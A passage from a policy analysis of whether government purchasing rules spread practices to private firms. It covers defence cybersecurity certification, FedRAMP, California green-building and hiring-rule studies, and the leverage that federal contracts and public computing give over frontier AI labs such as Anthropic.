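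Self-assessment under the new scheme began on November 10, 2025. Outside audits were to become a general condition of winning the relevant contracts a year later, but the Pentagon suspended that second phase on July 13, 2026. It ordered contracting officers to accept only self-assessments and to remove audit requirements from open solicitations and, over time, from existing contracts, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a chronicle by Secureframe, which sells compliance software. The 110 requirements still apply, and the Pentagon enforces them through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

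A survey published during the suspension shows the results of self-assessment (MeriTalk, 2026). Merrill Research questioned 302 defence contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and so benefits when contractors feel unprepared.

| Year | Average score that contractors reported | Share very or extremely confident that their score was accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
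| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

Only 67% of the firms had submitted a score, and just 1% considered themselves completely ready for certification. The rise in scores could mean that security improved, that firms marked themselves more generously, or both. Confidence may have fallen because firms understood the requirements better and realised they had never met them. Contractors did report that the requirements had become easier to understand.

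Actual audit results are more informative. Of the surveyed firms that had been audited, 63% passed at the first attempt. Nearly all the audited firms had paid outside advisers to help them prepare, so the other 37% presumably thought they were ready. Firms that had not yet volunteered for an audit would probably have done worse.

### The argument over cost

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, argued that the scheme was driving small firms out of defence work. The Pentagon relied on Small Business Administration estimates that a small firm would spend $593,800 on each certification with an outside audit, and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. Davies also thought there were too few assessors for the November deadline, as the War Department (2026) reported when it announced the suspension. In March 2026, there were 103 approved assessor firms, and 1,074 companies had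 obtained a Level 2 certificate.

Compliance can be a heavy expense for small firms. LOGZONE's two contracts brought in $682,000 over several years, and a bill of $388,600 would have taken more than half of that. But those two estimates suggest that dropping the audit saves only about a third of the cost. The rest presumably goes toward meeting requirements that contractors had already promised to meet. The Pentagon's earlier estimates for the assessments alone were much lower, from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type.

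The shortage of assessors is also open to dispute. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for it. In June the Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, pointed out that November 10 was only the date when new solicitations could start to require audits, so not all contractors needed a certificate by then.

Supporters of audits doubt that anything else can show whether contractors comply. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity". In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped create the scheme, objected to loosening the standard (Arrington, 2026). The Cyber AB, which has an interest in the survival of private assessors, told the Pentagon that it favoured keeping them while cutting unnecessary cost and duplicated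 paperwork.

Davies also objected that "compliance doesn't equal security". An audit records one moment, and the 110 requirements protect data but do little to keep a factory's machinery running during an attack. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the Pentagon wants continuous checks instead. The criticism is fair for an audit every three years, and it applies more strongly to the self-assessment every three years that remains in the meantime.

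A task force began a 60-day review on the day of the suspension. It received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and Davies said over half supported the pause and some degree of reform. Universities, which also do defence research, asked for more flexible requirements and more help from Pentagon experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). Several industry groups complained that officials label information so inconsistently that suppliers must protect data that may not be sensitive. In October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

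Some large contractors continue to press their own suppliers on security. According to Secureframe, Lockheed Martin lets suppliers skip its risk questionnaire if they report a Level 2 assessment, even a self-assessment. Elbit Systems of America told suppliers after the suspension that some of them might still need an outside audit. These firms are in effect doing part of the Pentagon's work. Their demands could outlast its scheme, but so far they apply only to defence supply chains.

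The 110 requirements seem unlikely to spread further within firms. They apply to the systems that hold the government's information, so a contractor can put that information on a small, separate network and leave the rest of the company as it was. The Pentagon has encouraged this. GAO describes two pilot programmes, one of them run by the Army, that would give small companies access to secure computing environments for defence work. This is a sensible way to protect the data cheaply, but it removes most of the reason to secure anything else. A factory could not so easily have kept one set of gauges and inspectors for the Pentagon and another for its other customers, which may be part of why MIL-Q-9858 spread and the 110 requirements have not.

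Civilian agencies are moving towards similar rules with less checking. A rule proposed in June 2026 would require nearly every federal contractor to protect sensitive information, but contractors would attest to their own compliance.

### Cloud computing: guidance that became a condition of sale

The government has been more persistent with cloud services. In 2011 the White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should approve them and created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An approved outside firm usually assesses a provider's security against a common set of controls, and agencies can then reuse the result. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how FedRAMP soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and how Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Jessica Tillipman,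 who studies government procurement, expects federal testing of AI models to become a condition of sale in much the same way.

GAO found in 2019 that 15 of 24 agencies did not always follow the guidance to use FedRAMP, and one was using 90 cloud services that had not gone through it. But authorisations had more than doubled in two years. Like FedRAMP authorisation, an Orange Book rating had let a manufacturer sell to many agencies after one evaluation, but it did not bring dependable sales. Cloud providers, by contrast, could see that a large and growing market depended on their assessments. The requirement also affects companies that sell nothing directly to the government, because defence contractors that store sensitive defence information in the cloud must use services that meet FedRAMP's standard or an equivalent one.

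Amazon and Microsoft responded by building separate government clouds, with restricted staff and data centres, for their more sensitive public customers. Google instead obtained FedRAMP's highest rating for much of its ordinary commercial cloud, and Amazon's commercial regions in the United States have a lower rating. Private customers of these commercial services therefore share infrastructure that assessors have checked for the government. Customers are still responsible for configuring their own accounts securely, and FedRAMP does not require private customers to do so.

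## How large is the effect of public purchasing rules on private firms?

Google's commercial cloud passed the US government's security assessment, but nobody knows how secure it would have been without the government's requirements, since banks and hospitals also wanted secure storage. The same problem arises in biotechnology, nuclear power and defence, because historians can't observe how each industry would have developed under different rules. Historians also tend to write about the rules that spread, such as the military quality standard behind ISO 9001, and not about the many contract terms that no commercial firm copied.

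A better design compares similar firms or places with and without the rule. Suppose a government requires its software suppliers to let outsiders test the products it buys. Over three years, the share of those suppliers that also have their commercial products tested rises from 20% to 50%. If the share rose from 20% to 40% among similar firms with no government contracts, the rule probably accounts for only 10 points of the suppliers' 30-point rise. A researcher relying on a case history would attribute all 30 to the rule.

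Comparing firms with and without government contracts misleads if the two groups were already changing at different rates, for instance because careful firms are the ones that seek government work. Researchers therefore check whether the groups followed similar trends before the rule. If firms without contracts copy the practice, the gap shrinks and the comparison understates the rule's effect.

### Green buildings in California

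*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) comes closest to directly measuring norm transfer from a purchasing rule. In the early 2000s, some Californian cities decided that their own new buildings must meet an environmental standard. Most chose LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), which the non-profit US Green Building Council had launched in 1998. A building is certified if it earns enough points for features that range from bicycle racks to the clean-up of polluted land. The paper's main comparison leaves out seven cities that also imposed green rules on private developers, so any extra private certification in the remaining cities would be norm transfer.

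Cities that adopted such rules had about 144,000 people on average, against 25,000 elsewhere, and their residents were richer and more environmentally minded. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched cities on population and on the Toyota Prius's share of local cars, a rough measure of residents' environmental preferences. They dropped the largest cities, which had no counterpart. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and votes on environmental ballot measures, which the matching had not used. Simcoe and Toffel then did much the same for cities that had no rule but bordered one that did.

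For each city, the study counted the private buildings that developers registered for LEED certification between 2001 and 2008, and the architects, contractors and other professionals who passed the LEED exam.

| | Cities with the rule | Neighbouring cities without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cities studied | 26 | 80 |
| Matched comparison cities | 180 | 291 |
| Extra private LEED registrations for each year since the rule began | 2.1 (about 30% of the average total) | 0.15 (12%) |
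| Extra accredited professionals for each year since the rule began | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

By 2008 the adopting cities' rules were about three years old on average, so the first estimate implies six or seven extra private green buildings in each city. An earlier draft found that LEED spread nearly twice as fast among private developers in adopting cities, according to NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013).

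The neighbouring cities help to rule out the possibility that officials in an adopting city might have favoured green projects when they issued building permits, because those officials had no say over permits outside their own city.

The results are less solid when Simcoe and Toffel compare each city with its own past. The estimate for private buildings in adopting cities is still positive, but it could be due to chance because there are so few cities. The estimates for neighbouring cities are statistically significant, but professionals there were already taking the exam at a faster rate than their counterparts before the rule next door began. The researchers suggest that public debate before the vote might explain this, but the cause could also be unrelated to the rule.

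Simcoe and Toffel also tried to explain why private developers responded. They favour the explanation that the rules broke a deadlock. Developers were reluctant to build green while few local architects knew how, and architects were reluctant to train while few developers asked for it. The city's own buildings gave architects a reason to start training. The data did not support two other explanations. The effect was no larger where residents cared more about the environment, as it should have been if the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED. It was also no larger in small cities, where suppliers face less competition, as it should have been if the rules had worked by making green materials and advice cheaper.

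This explanation requires professionals and green buildings to each increase the other. Their numbers rise together, but a local fashion for green building could raise both even if neither affected the other. Simcoe and Toffel therefore used instrumental variables, which shift the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through it.

To estimate how the supply of accredited professionals affected private registrations, the study used the number of adopting cities 25 to 50 miles away as an instrument. Architects and contractors often work that far from their offices, but a distant city's rule about its own buildings should otherwise matter little to a local developer. The study found that doubling the number of accredited professionals within 25 miles led to about 0.4 more private registrations in a city. To estimate the reverse effect, it used the number of new buildings of all kinds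 as the instrument, holding population constant, and found that each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals.

The first of these estimates would be too high if developers also learned directly from distant cities, which is plausible for a company that builds across a region. Simcoe and Toffel also acknowledge that influence in both directions is necessary for a deadlock but does not prove there was one.

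The study also warns against applying its result too widely, because government accounts for about 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, LEED was new, and owners of certified buildings could charge 3% to 5% more rent. A purchasing rule may do much less where the government is a minor customer or the practice is not profitable. The study also counted registrations, which show that a developer intends to seek a certificate, and did not measure energy use.

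### Hiring that kept changing after the contract ended

Miller could estimate the effect of Executive Order 11246, the hiring rule for federal contractors, because firms win and lose contracts in different years, mostly for reasons that have little to do with who works for them. His main sample covers 36,030 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped, which he compared with about 162,000 that never held a contract.

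Before the first contract, the Black share of employees at future contractors followed the same trend as the share elsewhere. It began to rise as soon as they became contractors, by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points a year depending on the comparison. The share started at about 14%, so five years at that rate raised it by roughly a twentieth. In the last years under contract it was rising by about 0.32 points a year. After the contract ended, it kept rising more slowly, by about 0.17 points a year, and the effect was still visible more than a decade later.

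Unlike the change in hiring, the contract's other effects did not last. Workplaces tended to grow around the time they became contractors and shrink around the time they stopped. Government business itself, rather than the rule attached to it, is therefore unlikely to have still been driving the change in hiring.

The strongest sign of norm transfer here is change that lasted after a firm's contract ended. The order covered all of a contractor's sites, so until then, better hiring anywhere in the firm was only compliance. Afterward, the firm continued any changes by choice and at its own expense.

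Even so, Miller measured who worked at a firm, not how the firm hired. The share of Black employees could have kept rising because they recommended the firm to people they knew, with no change in its formal hiring methods. Miller also cites research on police departments under court-ordered racial hiring quotas, which kept their gains after the orders ended but made no more.

His results also show how persistence can hide an effect. Earlier researchers had compared current contractors with all other firms, many of which were former contractors whose workforces were still changing. This comparison made the rule look weaker than it was, and some studies found no effect at all in the 1980s.

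The government achieved this with light enforcement. It reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces a year, and by 2001 had barred only 43 companies from federal contracts. The effect was larger at firms with several sites, which were historically more likely to be audited.

### The same rule with no effect

*Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a working paper by Noriko Amano-Patiño, Julian Aramburu and Zara Contractor, found no such effect after 2000. Their 2025 revision reached the same conclusion and also found no effect on pay.

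An earlier draft, from 2022, estimates that becoming a contractor raised the minority share of a firm's workforce by at most 0.65% of its starting level, for example from 30% to 30.2%. Because winning a contract can itself change a firm's hiring, the three economists also compared contractors on either side of the $50,000 threshold for a detailed hiring plan. The estimated effect there was at most 0.32%.

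Weak enforcement is part of their explanation, since the agency responsible lost 28% of its staff between 2001 and 2010. But they also found no measurable change at firms the agency did audit. The 2025 version describes a gap at these firms between complying with the law as written and making changes that affect the workforce. This looks like decoupling, and more audits of the same kind might not have fixed it.

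Another possibility is that by 2001 most large employers already used the methods that the rule had once prompted, so the rule had little further effect and a comparison could not detect how far the norm had spread. The 2022 draft offers some evidence against this explanation, because the rule also had no effect at firms that employed far fewer minority workers than their own benchmarks called for.

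Private firms may also follow a government that drops a practice. Zhang's *Regulatory Spillover and Workplace Racial Inequality* uses data on 11,311 firms from 1985 to 2015 to study the effect of state bans on affirmative action in the US public sector. The bans did not cover private firms, but growth in the Black share of managers slowed by more than half at firms headquartered in those states. The slowdown was mostly at firms with politically conservative chief executives. This suggests that some firms watch how the government runs itself even when no contract is at stake, and more readily copy practices they already agree with.

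President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on January 21, 2025, and its regulations lapsed on October 26, 2026, under the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026). The change tests whether firms keep practices that a rule once required, but the results will be hard to interpret because every contractor lost the rule on the same day, leaving none under it for comparison. Tillipman notes that the government has also begun to demand certifications from contractors aimed against diversity programmes. This gives firms a reason to abandon the old practices, beyond no longer being required to keep them.

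### Safer cars and accessible software

Two other purchasing rules have a reputation for changing whole markets, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

*Public Law 88-515* (U.S. Congress, 1964) required passenger vehicles bought for federal use to meet safety standards. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars for federal agencies, listed 17 features for 1967 models, including padded dashboards, dual brakes and steering columns designed to collapse in a crash. The government bought only a tiny share of the roughly nine million cars sold each year, but the trade magazine Automotive Fleet predicted in *Looking Ahead to Safety Action* that the list would "tend to become minimum requirements" and a basis for legislation. American carmakers fitted dual brakes to their ordinary 1967 models, and General Motors and Chrysler added collapsible steering columns.

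The timing is consistent with an effect from the purchasing rule, but carmakers were also under other pressures. *A Moment in Time*, an official history (Weingroff 2021), describes Senate hearings that began in March 1965 and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which appeared that November. In March 1966 General Motors admitted to having Nader investigated, and the scandal made the book a bestseller. President Lyndon Johnson signed a general car safety law on September 9, with standards that would bind all makers from the 1968 models, according to Time's *Autos Set for Safety*. The purchasing rule therefore applied alone for only about one model year, and by then manufacturers knew that a law was coming.

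The GSA's list had a clearer influence on the law. In the 1966 act, the U.S. Congress gave officials until January 31, 1967, less than five months, to issue the first standards and told them to base these on existing ones. The GSA's list was ready to use. Quality assurance reached nuclear plants in a similar way, when regulators turned a military purchasing standard into a licensing rule.

Later events suggest that the government had limited power as a car buyer. In early 1968 the GSA told senators that it might switch to compact cars, perhaps foreign ones. It was short of bids, and the law capped what it could pay for a new sedan at $1,500 (Walberg 1968, in *Whither are we going?*). By 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that the GSA "again" set standards for its own cars above the legal minimum, which implies that the GSA had stopped doing so.

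Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Tillipman writes that it reshaped the commercial market. In her account, sellers had to document how far their products complied, other large buyers began asking for the same documents, and building accessibility into every product was cheaper than keeping two versions. This is plausible, but she gives no measurements. Sellers usually write the documents themselves, so the spread of these documents is better evidence of demand for self-attestation than of accessible software. Lawsuits and international web standards were also pushing firms to make their products accessible. In 2025 WebAIM, an American non-profit, ran an automated check on a million home pages and found accessibility failures on about 95% of them. Most of those sites have no federal customer, so this is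 not a fair test of Section 508, but it shows that accessibility is still far from universal.

### What a study of AI labs would need

The measured effects range from none, for the hiring rule after 2001, to substantial, for green buildings. Conditions in California were unusually favourable because a LEED certificate hangs in the lobby and a developer soon learns whether tenants will pay more for the building. Much of a frontier AI lab's safety work is invisible to customers. None of these rules concerned rare catastrophes, where a firm could skip a precaution for years without visible consequence.

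Suppliers can also carry practices from public projects to private ones. Architects who learned the LEED green-building standard while designing a city hall could later use it on an office block. AI labs share some suppliers, including cloud companies and outside testers, but they do much of their safety work themselves. A purchasing rule would therefore probably spread outside testing or secure hosting more easily than it would change how a lab trains its models.

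A study of labs would first need an outcome that outsiders measured the same way at every company, for several years before and after a rule took effect. The outcome would have to come from commercial models that the contract did not cover. Suitable measures might include how long independent testers had with a model before release, or whether hired attackers could steal a copy of it. Published safety policies would be easier to count, but counting them would have the same weakness as counting certificates.

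The small number of labs is a harder problem. Simcoe and Toffel had 26 adopting cities and still could not rule out chance in their before-and-after comparison. There are only a handful of frontier labs. They watch each other closely and staff move between them, so a lab without the contract term would make a poor comparison. Researchers could get better evidence from the hundreds of smaller companies that sell AI products to agencies, although the results might not hold for frontier labs. They could also compare models within one lab, if a rule covered only some of its models.

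Using Miller's approach would require studying labs that have left government work. Early in 2026, after a contract dispute, the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. Researchers could check whether the company afterwards kept any safeguards it had built for government customers. But this was one company in an open dispute with its customer, and Tillipman reports that a court temporarily blocked both the label and the order.

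Governments could make such research easier by applying a new term first to contracts above a certain value, or to agencies chosen at random, and by measuring all suppliers beforehand. The threshold in the hiring rule made that kind of comparison possible, but researchers did not use it until decades later.

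## How much leverage do public contracts give over a frontier AI lab?

By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It could therefore bring in at most $100 million a year on average, and possibly much less.

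That would have been about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but the company grew so quickly that the same sum was roughly 0.15% of its revenue by the third quarter of 2026. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives the latest totals. These totals are easy to confuse with contract ceilings and annualised revenue.

| Anthropic's business | Amount | Kind of figure |
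|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, July 2025 | Up to $200 million | Ceiling over two years |
| All revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Actual |
| All revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Actual |
| Public-sector revenue expected in 2026 | Over $500 million | Annualised forecast |
| All revenue, end of October 2026 | $80 billion | Annualised estimate |

Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, so for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, it is far more than the company has ever earned in 12 months. The $80 billion figure is an estimate from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile written for investors. Anthropic's head of public sector gave the $500 million forecast to a court in March 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

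In the autumn Anthropic said government agency contracts supplied less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure may leave out some public business, because the Pentagon gets Anthropic's model, Claude, through other companies' platforms, and defence contractors build Claude into their own products. Even so, the share is small. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7%, at least five times as much as government agencies.

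The Pentagon agreements matter even less to the larger companies. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, and Google's parent, Alphabet, had more than $400 billion. An extra $100 million a year would equal less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue and about 0.025% of Alphabet's. But Google sells the government much more than AI models. Since 2022 it has been one of four suppliers in a Pentagon cloud programme with a shared ceiling of $9 billion, though Alphabet does not report how much it earns from government agencies.

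In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access for $1, and Google charged 47 cents. The labs clearly weren't seeking immediate revenue at those prices. Anthropic expected its public-sector business to grow to multiple billions of dollars within five years, so it had more to lose from a quarrel with the government than its existing sales.

### When a lab complies, splits its products or leaves

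Suppose the government tells Marlow, a hypothetical AI lab, that it will buy only from companies that protect their models from theft with much stricter security. Marlow can secure all its products, at a cost of C. It can build a separate government version, at a cost of S. Or it can refuse, and expect to lose L:

L = q × (G + s × P)

G is Marlow's profit from government contracts, and P is its profit from private customers that are government contractors. The share of P that Marlow would lose if it refused is s, and q is the chance that the government carries out its threat. Marlow chooses whichever of C, S and L is smallest. The figures below are illustrative, in millions of dollars a year, and assume the government always carries out its threat.

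| Marlow's situation | C: secure everything | S: separate version | L: refuse | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contracts earn 50 | 400 | 80 | 50 | Leave |
| Government contracts earn 250 | 400 | 80 | 250 | Split |
| Government contracts earn 50, and refusing also loses a quarter of the 2,000 earned from contractors | 400 | 80 | 550 | Split |
| As above, but contractors must use the secure version for all their work | 400 | 450 | 550 | Comply everywhere |

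Including the contractors raises Marlow's loss from refusing from 50 to 550, but Marlow still sells a separate secure version, because that satisfies every customer who needs one and costs a fifth as much as securing everything. The loss from refusing determines whether Marlow stays in the government market, but the stricter security spreads to its other customers only if securing everything (C) costs less than making a separate version (S).

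In the last case, contractors have to use the secure version even for work unrelated to the government. Much of Marlow's commercial business then needs that version, and running two large systems with separate staff and data centres costs more than securing one. A contract term could produce this result if it applied to all of a contractor's work and flowed down to its AI suppliers.

Labs need much less pressure to adopt a cheap practice. If securing everything cost only 30, Marlow would do it in all four cases. But if the government carried out its threats only one time in ten, L would be at most 55, and Marlow would refuse in all four cases at the original cost. Computer makers faced a similar choice under the Orange Book, when agencies kept buying systems without a security rating.

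Anthropic's court filings suggest how much contractors can add to the loss. After the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, Anthropic expected to immediately lose more than $150 million a year in business with the department. Its finance chief estimated that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 13 times as much. Most of the difference came from customers who might take the government's orders as a reason to drop Claude altogether. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, because it was asking the court for emergency relief.

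It is unclear how much of this pressure the government can legally apply. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that this exceeded the powers Congress had given him. In September a divided federal appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The designation on its own covers only purchases for national security systems.

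The model also leaves out things that a company may value more than profit. Hegseth had warned Anthropic that it could lose business with the Pentagon and all its partners, and it refused his terms anyway. A lab may also fear losing staff or customers if it gives in. In this case the government was demanding fewer limits on its use of Claude, so a government can also use its leverage against a safety practice.

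### What the government versions contain

AI labs have mostly chosen to offer separate government versions of their products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for agencies to run in their own Microsoft cloud accounts, and Google followed with Gemini for Government. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also host AI models in clouds reserved for government customers, including some for classified work. These arrangements mainly protect the government's data and do little to change how the models behave.

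The best-documented version is Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how it differs from commercial Claude, and neither side disputed the facts. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy.

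Claude Gov has only some of these protections. Its monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon's usage policy also allowed work that the commercial one did not, such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing the policy.

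The government version therefore has weaker safeguards than the commercial one, the opposite of what a safety term in a contract is meant to achieve. Some of this is reasonable. A public health laboratory has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to want a supplier reading its questions. In 2025 the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to adapt the service.

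The Pentagon controls one check on Claude Gov. Before the department approves a new model, it and the cloud providers test the model's security and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The tests could uncover a fault that commercial customers would also want fixed, but no published example shows this happening.

There is also no documented case of a safety feature moving from a government version of a model into a commercial one. The nearest example is a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic developed with the US agency that maintains the country's warheads and announced in August 2025. Anthropic runs it on commercial Claude traffic, but it came from a testing partnership rather than Claude Gov. Where protections have moved between the two product lines, they seem to have gone from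 the commercial models to the government ones, with some removed.

Security may be easier to transfer. In June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP's cloud security authorisation at the highest level for unclassified information. As with Google's cloud, private customers benefit only if they share the computers and staff that serve the government.

### Leaving the public market

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the General Services Administration also ended the contract that offered the company's services to all three branches of government.

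The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude. Until recently, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Depending on a supplier can limit a government's leverage, because the government cannot easily carry out a threat to leave. But another supplier was ready here. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon hours after the ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), and Anthropic had offered to help hand over the work to a competitor.

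Competition among labs for public contracts makes it easier for the government to insist on its terms. But if the government demanded an expensive safety practice and every leading lab refused, it would have to drop the demand or do without the best models. A lab that gave up its contracts would also no longer be bound by any safety terms in them. This is a problem for a government that wants to influence the most capable models, because the labs most willing to leave are probably those with the most private business.

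Anthropic never left government work completely. On March 26 a federal judge blocked the ban while the case continued, and in April news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model useful for cybersecurity. The episode shows how quickly agencies can stop using a supplier's products, but not how much a lab would lose by staying out of government work for several years.

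### Is public money too small to matter?

Anthropic's growth after the ban is the best evidence that a lab can do without government contracts. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the ban, up 144% from the first quarter, and it rose another 47% in the third. The publicity may even have helped, since Quartz reported that paid consumer subscriptions had more than doubled in the months after the dispute began and that the Claude app had briefly topped Apple's download charts.

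SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies were critical to its business. Threatening to stop buying its launches would give the government much more leverage over SpaceX than a similar threat would give it over Anthropic.

Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, so its growth does not show that the dispute cost it nothing. The court order also kept the full ban from taking effect. Still, the private deals listed in Anthropic's March filings suggest a smaller loss than its executives feared. Talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions had been disrupted, one customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut its contract by $5 million. A partner also switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. Together these come to about $300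 million, some of it only delayed, against $33.2 billion in actual revenue over nine months.

The argument that public contracts matter beyond their size depends on several things that sales figures do not show:

- **Business customers.** More than 100 companies asked Anthropic what the dispute would mean for them. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that buyers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. A bank may not want to build its systems around a model that a later order could force it to remove.
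- **Classified work.** Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret facility clearance. A lab without one cannot easily replace a rival, and a lab that loses its clearance may need a long time to return.
- **Suppliers.** Nvidia, which sells Anthropic the chips it depends on, also does business with the US military. Axios pointed out that Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have made Nvidia stop selling to Anthropic.
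- **Investors.** Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, about $70 billion of it in the next 12 months. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2026, so it relies heavily on outside money. Its finance chief told the court that the government's actions would make raising money more expensive.
- **Permits and export licences.** A lab needs official approval for some data centres and, at times, for foreign sales. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company turned them off for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions.

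The evidence on investors is mixed. In May 2026, while its dispute with the government was still in court, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. Investors evidently thought its private business outweighed the risk, at least while a court was limiting the government's actions.

The export restrictions are the strongest evidence that the government has influence beyond its spending, because they affected every customer at once. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, since a similar order could cost it billions. But the government could have imposed the restrictions even if it had never bought anything from Anthropic, so they are not evidence that contracts give much leverage.

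Public contracts alone probably give the government enough leverage to get a special version of a model, since labs have built these for customers who pay them very little. Contracts are less likely to change a lab's commercial models, unless the change is cheap or contractors need it for all their work. A lab that worries about its next export licence may agree to more than its contracts require, much as the public television station WNET tried not to upset its critics in Washington. But this pressure depends on what the officials in office want, and a lab may struggle to predict which safety practices will please them.

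## Can access to public computing and land carry safety conditions?

A lab that can do without government contracts still needs chips, electricity and land. Governments own supercomputers and a great deal of land, and can attach conditions to the use of both. So far, though, labs have mostly supplied public computing programmes rather than used them, and the clearest American attempt to write safety duties into a lease lasted six months.

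### The size of public computing

The largest public plans are for the EU's AI gigafactories, seven data centres for training and running very large models. The *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, gives their size in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Public computing | AI chips | Status |
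|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | Running |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 H100 equivalents | Running |
| Solstice, US Energy Department | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwells | Announced in October 2025 |
| Seven EU gigafactories, first phase | At least 220,000 H100 equivalents | Winners due in early 2027 |
| The same seven at full size | At least 600,000 H100 equivalents | Depends on the next EU budget |

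The EU would pay up to €5 billion for the gigafactories over several years, and member states would pay at least as much. With private money included, EuroHPC JU expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so all seven might cost €28 billion or more. By comparison, Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months alone total about $70 billion. In October 2025 the company said that a single deal with Google would bring it more than a gigawatt of capacity during 2026, while the combined minimum for all seven gigafactories at full size is 930 megawatts.

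Each user gets only a small share of these totals. The largest award in Britain's 2026 call for projects was 1.4 million chip-hours, enough to run about 320 chips continuously for six months. That is generous for a university group but very little for a frontier lab.

### What users have to agree to

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers free use of computers, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the foundation unveiled a permanent operations centre for NAIRR (GovExec, 2026), which will cost $35 million over five years (Granted, *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, 2026). Slides from ISI, a computing institute at the University of Southern California, describe equal access for academic and non-profit organisations of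 any size.

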